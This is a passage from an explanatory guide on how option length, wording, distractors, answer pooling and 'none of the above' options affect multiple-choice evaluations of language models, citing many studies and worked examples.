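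The models may be reacting to an option that stands out rather than to length itself. Zhao and colleagues lengthened all three distractors, which left the correct option as the only short one. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 64.8%, almost the same as with the original options, and Llama 3.1 70B rose to 82.4%.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (October 2026) found in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* that models that read images did not behave this way. They tested the models on photographs of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. Each option described a different species, breed or vehicle model, and GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in four versions: all long, all short, only the correct one short, and only the correct one long. The table gives accuracy in percent on the bird photographs, with species names left out of the descriptions.

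| Model | All long | All short | Correct short, distractors long | Correct long, distractors short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

The long descriptions also contain more detail, so the effects of length and information are mixed. A fuller description of the right bird gives a model more to match against the photograph, which could account for part of the gain in the last column. The losses are harder to explain this way. In the second and third columns the correct description is about equally short, and only the distractors get longer. Their added details give a model more chances to notice a mismatch, yet GPT-4o lost 17.7 points and o4-mini lost 21.7. Claude lost nothing on birds but 11.7 points on dogs.

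Adding the species names cut the difference between GPT-4o's last two columns from 47.7 points to 15.5. Blurring the photographs increased the difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 66.8 points to 72.0. Length, like option order, seems to matter more when a model has weaker evidence for the right answer.

Neither study separates length from detail. An evaluator could try to separate them by padding an option with empty words, for example changing "A burst pipe" to "The reason was that a pipe had burst". In an ordinary extraction test, keeping the options similar in length and form is simpler. If the correct value is "Orrin Shipping Ltd, a freight company" and the distractors are bare names, a model may pick the correct value because of its form.

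### Familiar wording

Wording matters differently under cloze scoring, which ranks options by the probability of their text. A model can know a fact and still give a low probability to an unusual phrasing of it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with two one-billion-parameter models. One was trained on English documents, and the other on the same documents after a language model had translated them into Spanish and back. Both should have learned the same facts, but on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%.

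The researchers then wrote several paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable wording. With this method, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the first model went from 4.4 points ahead to 1.3 points behind, so the method doesn't always remove the difference.

Using the most probable wording for only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8 points in a one-billion-parameter model and about 14 in larger ones. Doing so for only the distractors lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. The direction of these changes is expected because the method selects the wording to which the model assigns the highest probability, but their size shows how much a cloze score can depend on the test writer's phrasing. For example, the models assigned a higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an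 edge of the mineral across a tile". Some distractors had been easy to reject only because they were awkwardly worded. These results don't directly apply to tests in which the model answers with a letter.

### Words copied from the passage

When a question is about a text, a model can choose an option because it repeats the text's words, whether or not it answers the question. In the earlier museum passage, for example, the east wing closed for repairs to the roof and the west wing closed after a pipe burst. The question is why the west wing closed, and the options come in two invented wordings.

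| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Work on the top of the building | Repairs to the roof |
| B | A pipe burst | Damage to the plumbing |
| C | To save money on heating | To save money on heating |
| D | Fire | Fire |

B is correct both times. A model that only looks for words from the passage will choose B in the first wording and A in the second, while a model that connects the west wing with the pipe will choose B in both. Because both models answer the first wording correctly, an evaluator who suspects word matching should paraphrase the passage in the correct option and reuse the passage's words in a distractor.

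Test designers have long known that matching words can be enough to answer a question. According to Zhao and colleagues, the harder part of ARC contains only questions that simple retrieval and word co-occurrence methods could not answer.

In extraction tasks, names and dates usually have to stay as they are, so the evaluator can't paraphrase the correct option and has to use the distractors to check for word matching. In the Mara Lind item, "Halden Bank" and "Orrin Shipping" both appear in the sentence and "Corran Foods" does not. A model that matches words can rule out Corran Foods, but it still has to work out which of the other two employed her after the move.

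### Rephrasing the stem

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the stems of almost 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and kept the options and their order unchanged. On average, the 34 models they tested gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

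Among the models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent. One likely reason is that six of the weakest models had nearly identical accuracies of about 25% on all six benchmarks, as they would if they always gave the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy. On medical questions, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that Gemma 2 was the most consistent model tested and the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%.

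Newer results suggest that paraphrase does less harm than typing errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the worst score from three kinds of paraphrase for each benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 percentage points on average and the six open models lost at most 1.18, but GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. Claude lost 6.49 points when the questions contained typos, missing words and similar damage. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may be easy partly because GPT-4o wrote them and may have standardised the language. Their figures are also differences in score, which don't show how many answers changed.

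Studies of medical questions have compared the answers directly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked models questions about patient records in two wordings, with free-form answers. Llama-3.3-70B's two answers had the same meaning 97.9% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, consistency under rewording ranged from 67% to 93% across ten models. That part of the test had only 15 questions, so the most consistent model changed one answer and the least consistent changed five. Two identical runs of one model on the full test agreed 97.2% of the time, which suggests that a small part of the inconsistency would appear without rewording.

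Scores can also rise after rewording. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from an F1 of 0.65 to 0.80 on paraphrased questions about clinical guidelines, while OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.91 to 0.825 on questions about drug labels. Strict answer extraction can exaggerate the effect of rewording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found much less sensitivity to the prompt after replacing fixed extraction rules with a language model as judge.

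### Turning options into true-or-false questions

An evaluator can also present one option at a time and ask whether it is right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, treated this as one of three variants that test the same knowledge, along with shuffled options and replaced labels. They found that models often answered a question correctly in one variant but incorrectly in another, especially models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They recommend ranking models by consistent accuracy, which counts only the questions a model answers correctly in every variant.

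Zhao and colleagues turned each question into two statements, one with the correct option and one with a random distractor, and counted the question as correct only if the model judged both correctly. Random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, the same as on a four-option question, and always answering "true" scores zero. GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.7% with multiple choice to 59.5% with statements. It got 56.8% of questions right in both formats, 27.9% only as multiple choice and 2.7% only as statements.

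This drop looks worse than it is, because a model that judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, with independent errors, gets both right only 59% of the time. The task has also changed, since the model can no longer compare the options. The relation-extraction experiments described earlier showed a similar loss when a model judged each candidate separately. Converting a question to true-or-false statements changes its difficulty, even though it may still require the same knowledge.

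Models may also pick long options because they compare the options with one another. In the ordinary format, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6% on bird questions with short correct descriptions and long distractors, and 93.4% with the lengths reversed. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked about each description separately, the scores were 62.8% and 45.7%. A long description judged by itself may contain more details that the model can reject.

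Some questions can't be converted. The checklist in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* rules out turning a question into a fill-in-the-blank item if its stem depends on the list of options, as many that begin "Which of the following" do, or if one option combines others. The same caution applies to turning options into statements. "Which is the most suitable treatment?" may have a clear answer among four options, but a statement that one treatment is suitable could be true of several.

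### "All of the above"

An option that refers to other options can lose its meaning when the evaluator reorders them. Suppose a question asks which animals lay eggs and lists ducks, frogs, salmon and "all of the above", in that order. If a rotation moves "all of the above" to the top, it refers to nothing, and the other three options are all true. If it comes second, it refers to only one animal. A model that changes its answer for these orders may be reading the question correctly.

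These options also tend to appear in the same position. In the MMLU sample that Hanna and Feng used, 78 questions had an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". That option was the correct answer in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was at D. In a test that uses only the published order, a model that handles such options badly will seem to avoid D, and one that chooses them too readily will seem to favour D, so either tendency can be mistaken for a position bias.

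Judging the options one at a time lowers accuracy. On the 78 questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.6% when it saw the whole list and 53.8% when it rated each option alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 83.3% to 60.3%.

Evaluators can leave these questions out of an order test, or keep the combined option last and reorder only the others. Writing "all of the other options" keeps the reference correct in any order, but each of the other options is still true. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the phrasing of an option for declining to answer also matters, and the section on the none-of-the-above option covers this.

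### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

A paraphrase that changes the right answer can make a good model look unstable. Suppose an evaluator rewrites 1,000 question stems and accidentally changes the correct option in 30 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will change its answer on those 30, giving it a flip rate of 3%. The faulty rewrites could explain most of the flips for a model that changes 40 answers, but at most a tenth for a model that changes 300. Evaluators therefore need to check paraphrases more carefully when they test better models.

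The first safeguard is to show the rewriter the whole question. Lunardi and colleagues gave the rewriter only the text to be paraphrased, and told it to avoid negations and complete sentence fragments. That is risky for a stem that asks which option is *not* true, or one that the options are meant to complete. Their evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning is also indirect. They point out that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, but adding paraphrases can't lower that number, whether they are good or bad. They leave manual checks to future work.

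*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol misunderstood a survey question when given only its incomplete stem, and wrote five versions that the original options could not answer. When it also saw the options, all five versions worked. For *RoParQ* (2025), the rewriter received the stem, the options and the correct answer, but could edit only the stem. The benchmark keeps only questions on which a judge model's success varied with the wording, so its scores don't measure how often models are unstable on ordinary questions.

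Next, the evaluator has to decide what counts as the same meaning. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests questions about chest X-rays, is stricter and requires the original and the paraphrase to have the same answer for every possible X-ray. *PSF-Med* generated five or six paraphrases per question and kept an average of 3.5.

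The Mara Lind item shows why the stricter standard is useful. "Which organisation employed Mara Lind after her move?" and "Where did Mara Lind become finance director?" have the same answer in the original sentence, but might not in another text. The second question may also be easier, because it repeats words that appear next to the correct name. "Which organisation has employed Mara Lind?" fails both standards, because Halden Bank is also a correct answer.

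Rewritten options also need to be checked against one another. Janeiro and colleagues delete any paraphrase that matches the wording of a different option. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) tells a language model to reject a distractor only if its meaning is completely identical to that of the correct option. Such a check would reject "a pipe that burst" as a distractor for "a burst pipe", but it could accept "water damage", which is also a defensible reason for closing the wing even though it means something different.

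People should therefore review a random sample of the questions, and those on which several strong models switch to the same new answer. A few faulty questions can affect a score. In *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models interpret audiovisual art, reviewers checked 400 questions and found 11 with unclear wording and three with equivalent options. After they corrected these 14, Claude's correct answers rose from 195 to 201 and Qwen's from 189 to 193.

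## What do the wrong options decide?

The wrong options affect how much knowledge a question requires, so replacing them changes the task. If they are weak, a model can rule them out and take what is left, but if they are plausible, it has to recognise the correct answer.

A longer version of the invented passage about Mara Lind shows how large the difference can be: "After nine years at Halden Bank, Mara Lind joined Orrin Shipping as finance director in 2019. She replaced Tom Verrin, who had left for Calder Rail. Her first task was to renegotiate a loan from Aster Insurance." The stem again asks which organisation employed Lind after her move, and the correct option is always Orrin Shipping. The last two columns give the expected accuracy of two crude strategies, picking at random among the options that are organisations and picking at random among those that appear in the passage.

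| Source of distractors | Distractors | Any organisation | Anything in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 2019; Finance director; Nine years | 100% | 25% |
| Right type, another text | Corran Foods; Tessel Airways; Brume Textiles | 25% | 100% |
| Right type, same text | Halden Bank; Calder Rail; Aster Insurance | 25% | 25% |

A model that combined the two strategies would get full marks on the first two sets without working out who employed Lind. Only the third set requires it to connect her, the move and the company.

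### What research on human tests found

Education researchers usually judge a distractor by who chooses it. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 four-option questions that nursing teachers in Hong Kong had written for their own exams. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and it attracted more low scorers than high scorers. Only 52.2% of the distractors met both conditions, and 10.2% were never chosen. Just 13.8% of the questions had three functioning distractors.

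Professional examiners have the same trouble. In the medical exams that *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* analysed, 68.3% of the distractors each attracted fewer than 5% of candidates. Some of this is unavoidable in easy questions, because if 95% of candidates answer correctly, at most one distractor can reach 5%.

Haladyna and Downing studied three testing programmes in *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* and concluded that items seldom contain more than three useful options. Michael Rodriguez reached a similar view in a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his recommendation of one correct option and two plausible wrong ones. According to Tarrant and colleagues, he found that going from four options to three made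 questions about four percentage points easier and slightly improved the tests' reliability.

Some of this applies to language models. A distractor that no model would choose adds nothing, so a question with ten options, seven of them absurd, is effectively a three-option question. But part of the case for three options is that students read less and can answer more questions in the time, which hardly matters for a model. The 5% rule needs many test-takers, whereas an evaluator with one model may have only one answer per question. A model may also not choose a distractor based on a common student mistake, because it can make different mistakes.

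### From four options to ten

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to make a test for language models harder by adding distractors. The researchers started from MMLU, removed the questions that more than four of eight fairly weak models got right, and added science and mathematics problems from other sources. They then had GPT-4-Turbo write six more distractors per question, for ten options in all. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on the new test, and its lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from one point to nine. The extra distractors can explain only part of these changes, because the questions were also harder.

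Model scores on the test have since saturated, so the benchmarking firm Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. Claude Fable 5.1 is first on the firm's final leaderboard, *MMLU Pro* (2026), with 92.38%.

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* shows the effect of the number of options more clearly. It used a language model to expand questions to up to ten options and tested five versions of each of two small models, trained on different numbers of options. The table gives the average accuracy of the five versions, in percent, before and after the correction for guessing described earlier.

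| Options | Llama-3.1-8B | Corrected | Qwen2-7B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.7 | 57 | 71.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 69.4 | 59 | 63.8 | 52 |
| 6 | 63.1 | 56 | 57.2 | 49 |
| 8 | 58.4 | 52 | 52.0 | 45 |
| 10 | 56.7 | 52 | 48.7 | 43 |

When the number of options rose from two to ten, both models lost more than 20 points of raw accuracy. After correction for guessing, Llama lost only about six points and Qwen lost none, so most of the raw drop came from the lower chance of guessing correctly. From four to ten options, the corrected scores fell by seven to nine points, so some of the added distractors probably drew the models away from the correct answer.

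### Answering without the question

Models can sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the options of questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models beat a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most often correct. Llama 2 70B chose the correct option on 58.5% of HellaSwag questions, 33 percentage points above the baseline.

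One possible explanation is that the models had memorised the tests. To check this, the researchers restored the stem but printed the correct option four times, left the options blank or omitted them. A model could then find the right letter only if it had memorised it in training. Accuracy beat the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This makes memorised letters an unlikely explanation, though this check would miss a model that had memorised an answer's wording but not its letter.

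Another explanation is that individual options contain cues, such as cautious phrasing that is more common in correct answers. The researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than with all four options, so they must also have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two models did better with single options. People wrote the correct options in HellaSwag and a model wrote the distractors, so a difference in style may have been enough to identify the correct one.

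A model might also work out the missing question. Someone who sees only "Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter" could guess that the question asks for the largest planet. Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. They then examined 43 ARC questions on which Llama had written an answerable question and picked the correct option, and found that 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the models' success, but probably not all of it.

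Newer models can also answer correctly from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models this way on ARC, MMLU and a graduate-level test. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. When models tried to infer the missing question on ARC, they got it right in 83% of the cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. The researchers argue that success without the question is not always a flaw, because it can require knowledge and reasoning. They treat the models' written reasoning as tentative evidence, since it may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and they can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

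Some of the reasoning was superficial. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the answer from the options.

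How clever the shortcut is matters less in an extraction test, because the evaluator wants to know whether the model can find a fact in a document. A model that infers the question from the options hasn't read the document. Running the items once with only the options, and once with the stem but no passage, shows how much of the score depends on the passage.

Adding harder distractors doesn't reliably stop models from answering correctly from the options alone. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared how well 27 models did this on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Most did worse on MMLU-Pro but still beat chance, and two Mistral models did better on it. Models that reason before answering gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models gained from MMLU's.

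### Answer pooling

When a test has several questions about the same text, the correct answer to one can be a tempting wrong answer to another. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, use this in a method called answer pooling. They take *N* questions about one passage, merge all their options into a single shuffled list of *M* options, and ask the model to assign a different option to each question. The method requires no new options or changes to the answer key.

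Pooling makes it much harder to get a whole group right by luck. A model that guesses has *M* options for the first question, *M* − 1 for the second and so on, down to *M* − *N* + 1 for the last. The number of possible assignments is the product of these, and only one is fully correct:

chance of guessing the whole group = 1 / [M × (M − 1) × … × (M − N + 1)] = (M − N)! / M!

Pooling the options from five four-option questions gives N = 5 questions and M = 20 options. If each question must get a different option, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 possible assignments, so the chance of getting all five right by random guessing is about 5.4 in 10 million. If the questions are asked separately, with four options each, the chance is 1 in 4⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

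A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the longer list, as long as no other option also answers the question. A model that chose the least bad of four options may now find something better among the answers to the other questions. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss the elimination credit:

elimination credit = multiple-choice accuracy − pooled accuracy on the same questions

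They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it was given. The models answered directly, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the eleven models tested on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The last column is a control.

| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit (points) | Unrelated pool |
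|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 14 | 90.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 15 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 24 | 76.1 |

The strongest model had a credit of 0.03 and the weakest 0.24, so ordinary multiple-choice questions made the two look closer than they were. Pooling also changed some rankings. Gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with ordinary questions but trailed it by about two points with pooled ones. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, InternVL3-8B fell from fourth to last of nine.

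The pooled prompt is longer and more complicated, which might lower scores by itself. As a control, the researchers kept the questions, the correct answers, the prompt and the number of options, but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from another group of questions. All eleven models then scored at least as high as with ordinary multiple choice, so the long list lowers scores only when it contains plausible wrong answers.

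The name "elimination credit" suggests a more specific cause than the experiment can show. A model that is fairly sure of an answer, but not certain, can also switch to another when more tempting options appear. Pooling also leaves models some chance to eliminate options. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of the options that models chose came from the question's own original four, compared with 20% by chance, so they could usually tell which options belonged to which question. This may help explain why the weakest model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had so little elimination credit even though much of its score may have come from guessing. That model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 31.1% with ordinary questions and 29.9% with pooled ones, a credit of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the strongest model.

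The evaluator can raise the difficulty again by making the groups larger. When the group size went from three questions to six, Qwen3-32B's share of fully correct groups fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%. Deleting correct answers from the pool turns the task into a test of whether the model declines to answer, which the section on the none-of-the-above option covers.

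Answer pooling suits extraction because a form usually has several fields for each document. The passage about Mara Lind could supply four questions: who employed her before the move, who employed her after it, where Verrin went and who made the loan. Each answer is then a same-text distractor for the other three questions. The pool should also contain extra organisations, since a model that identified three of the four answers could otherwise get the last one by elimination.

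### Distractors written by language models

Good distractors take people a long time to write, so evaluators often ask a language model for them. The simplest prompt contains the stem, the correct answer and a request for a number of good distractors, as in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026). In that study, the distractors from two Qwen models were more alike than those from different developers' models. Evaluators who want variety are therefore better off using models from more than one family.

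Other methods give the model that writes the wrong options more information. Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, retrieve similar questions as examples and have the model reason about why a wrong answer would be tempting. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts. It follows a plausible chain of facts to a wrong conclusion and has the model write a distractor from it. Systems for schools often learn from students' actual mistakes, according to the overview of the field in *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025).

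Alhazmi and colleagues judge their distractors by how well they match human-written ones. This measure is convenient, but a close match doesn't show that anyone will choose a distractor, since about half of the teachers' distractors in the Hong Kong study didn't function.

A real exam gives more direct evidence. Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, used GPT-4o to draft questions for a Swiss specialty exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Of 90 drafts, 45 were good enough to send to the review board, the board approved 23 after revision, and 12 appeared in the exam. Candidates answered these correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for new expert-written questions and 69.4% for older questions from the exam's item bank. Six of the 11 GPT-4o questions with a single best answer had no distractor that at least 5%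 of candidates chose, compared with two of the 11 new expert questions and five of the 56 older ones. The sample is small and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, but the result shows that expert review doesn't guarantee plausible distractors.

Evaluators can make distractors harder by testing them on a model and keeping the ones it wrongly chooses, but this biases the comparison against that model. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 200 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores about 80%, although the two were equally accurate on the full set. Eltahir and colleagues had a similar problem when they used three models to remove QuALITY questions that didn't need the passage. Those models were bound to do badly on the remaining questions without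 the passage, so the researchers left them out of that comparison.

The model that writes the distractors could also have an advantage if it recognises its own wrong answers. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo gained no such advantage on MMLU-Pro. The safest comparison is still between models that neither wrote nor selected the distractors.

### When a distractor is also correct

The closer a distractor is to the right answer, the more likely it is to be right too. If the passage added that Orrin Shipping belongs to the Dunmore Group, "Dunmore Group" would be a tempting distractor, but one could also argue that the group employs Lind. A model that chose it would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

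Distractors turn out to be correct often enough to affect results. After GPT-4-Turbo had written the extra options for MMLU-Pro, the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for distractors that might be correct, and experts reviewed its suggestions. They recorded 2,266 cases, 1,953 of them in questions from the original MMLU. The experts deleted the faulty distractors but kept the questions, which is why some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options.

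Pooling creates the same risk even if every original question is sound, because nobody has checked the options against the other questions in their group. Eltahir and colleagues gave three models the passage, one question, its correct answer and the pool, and asked whether any other option also answered the question. At least two of the three models flagged another option for 113 of 1,500 QuALITY questions (7.5%). That option was the correct answer to another question in 36 cases and a distractor in 77. The flagged questions were in 83 of the 300 groups, so leaving out every affected group would remove more than a quarter of the test.

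If all the flagged questions really had two equally good answers, a perfect reader that chose between them at random would score about 96%. Faulty questions could therefore explain some or even all of the three points that the strongest model lost to pooling. For weaker models, they can explain only a small part of the loss. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, got 52.0% of all groups fully right and 56.2% of the groups without flagged questions, compared with 64.3% under ordinary multiple choice.

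## What does a "none of the above" option test?

Besides making the distractors harder, an evaluator can remove the right answer, as in the twin item about Mara Lind, and see whether the model rejects the remaining options. Researchers have done this in several ways, which test different things. The table shows four designs for the question of which organisation employed Lind after her move. According to the sentence, the answer is Orrin Shipping.

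| Design | Listed options | Right response | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None option added beside the correct one | Halden Bank; Orrin Shipping; Corran Foods; None of the other options | Orrin Shipping | Needless declining |
| None option replaces the correct one | Halden Bank; Corran Foods; Tessel Airways; None of the other options | None of the other options | Invalid forced choice |
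| Correct option deleted, with permission to decline | Halden Bank; Corran Foods; Tessel Airways | Decline, as the prompt allows | Invalid forced choice |
| Correct option deleted without notice | Halden Bank; Corran Foods; Tessel Airways | Object, or write "Orrin Shipping" | Accepting a faulty question |

Adding a "none of the above" option alongside the correct answer measures needless declining, which is how often the model rejects the list when the right answer is on it. When the option replaces the correct answer, the model has to reject every listed company, but it can still do so by picking a letter. If the correct answer is deleted and the prompt says the model may decline, no letter stands for declining, so the model has to act on the instruction instead. If the correct answer is deleted and the prompt doesn't mention declining, the question tests whether the model will object without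 being told it may. A model that picks a wrong answer such as Halden Bank in that case may just be doing what the prompt asked.

A model that always chose "none of the above" would get full marks on questions where the correct option is missing. An evaluator therefore also needs questions in the same format that keep their correct option.

### When "none of the above" is right

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions. One version kept the original options, one replaced a random wrong option with "None of the above", and one replaced the correct option with it. Questions had four options in every version, and the models reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent.

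| Model | Original | None replaces a distractor | None replaces the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4 | 86.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.0 | 82.1 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 76.0 | 20.6 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 35.0 |

Tam and colleagues summarise the loss as 30–50% when "none of the above" is the right answer. Measured in percentage points, the loss is in that range for 20 of the 28 models and runs from 16 to 60 across all of them. When "none of the above" replaces a wrong answer instead, average accuracy falls by more than six points, although Tam and colleagues describe these results as similar to the baseline and the ranking of the models hardly changes. Replacing a wrong answer this way should make a question slightly easier, so much of that loss probably comes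 from models choosing "none of the above" when the right answer is listed.

The researchers took the idea from a long debate about exams for people. According to Tam and colleagues, DiBattista and colleagues found in 2014 that students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Research on eyewitnesses describes a similar tendency to pick someone from a line-up when the right response is to pick nobody. The option seems to affect a test's reliability less than its difficulty. In a 1990 study by Rich and Johanson, KR-20, a measure of how consistently a test's questions rank the people taking it, was 0.828 without "none of the above" options and 0.865 with them. KR-20 also averaged 0.93 or above in all the model tests.

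Education researchers also object that someone can correctly choose "none of the above" while believing something false, and the same applies to models. If a model misreads the sentence as saying that Lind joined Calder Rail, it will choose "none of the above" in the twin item, where Calder Rail isn't an option, and be marked correct. A correct answer to the twin item is good evidence only if the model also picks Orrin Shipping in the original.

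The loss depended heavily on the subject, from 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics to 66.3% in business ethics. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 14.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for business ethics, so only the order of the subjects is safe to use. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model works out the answer to a mathematics problem before looking for it among the options, but answers an ethics question by comparing the options with one another. Extraction should be closer to mathematics, because the model can find the value in the text before it looks at the options.

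The phrase on the none option matters as well. The table shows accuracy when that option was right, in percent.

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not found | 13.4 | 22.4 | 37.6 |
| No valid options | 21.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| None of the options given is correct | 25.6 | 35.8 | 49.4 |
| None of the above | 32.3 | 31.7 | 47.6 |

"Answer not found" did worst in all three models. It is also the vaguest of the four, since it could mean that a search failed rather than that the correct answer isn't listed.

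### Have the models memorised the answers?

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, interpret such losses as a sign of memorisation. If a model has seen a question in training, it may link the stem to the text of the right answer. "None of the other answers" shares no words or ideas with the stem, so that link doesn't help, and the model has to reject the alternatives one by one. They tested 16 models without asking for step-by-step reasoning. The tests used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance exam, both in English and Spanish.

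Accuracy on the English MMLU questions fell by an average of 57% relative to the original scores. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 86% to 40% is a 53% drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, well below what guessing would score. Models trained to reason lost less accuracy, with o3-mini falling from 89% to 65% and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 72% to 60%.

The private exam is the most useful control here, and its results suggest that memorised test questions are not the main cause of the lost accuracy. Models that had never seen the questions still lost 50% of their accuracy on average. The gap of about seven points between the two tests might come from memorisation, but the tests also differ in subject and difficulty. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also expected larger losses in each test's original language, since models are less likely to have seen the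 translations, but the average losses were slightly larger in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private exam it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

It's also unclear why remembering an answer should hurt a model's performance. A model that remembers that the answer is "Orrin Shipping" could easily notice that Orrin Shipping isn't among the options.

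Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, drew a similar conclusion from medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician checked whether this was now the right answer. Six models answered the original and modified versions of the 68 questions that passed, reasoning step by step.

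| Model | Correct, original | Correct, none option right | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 (2.7–18.9) |
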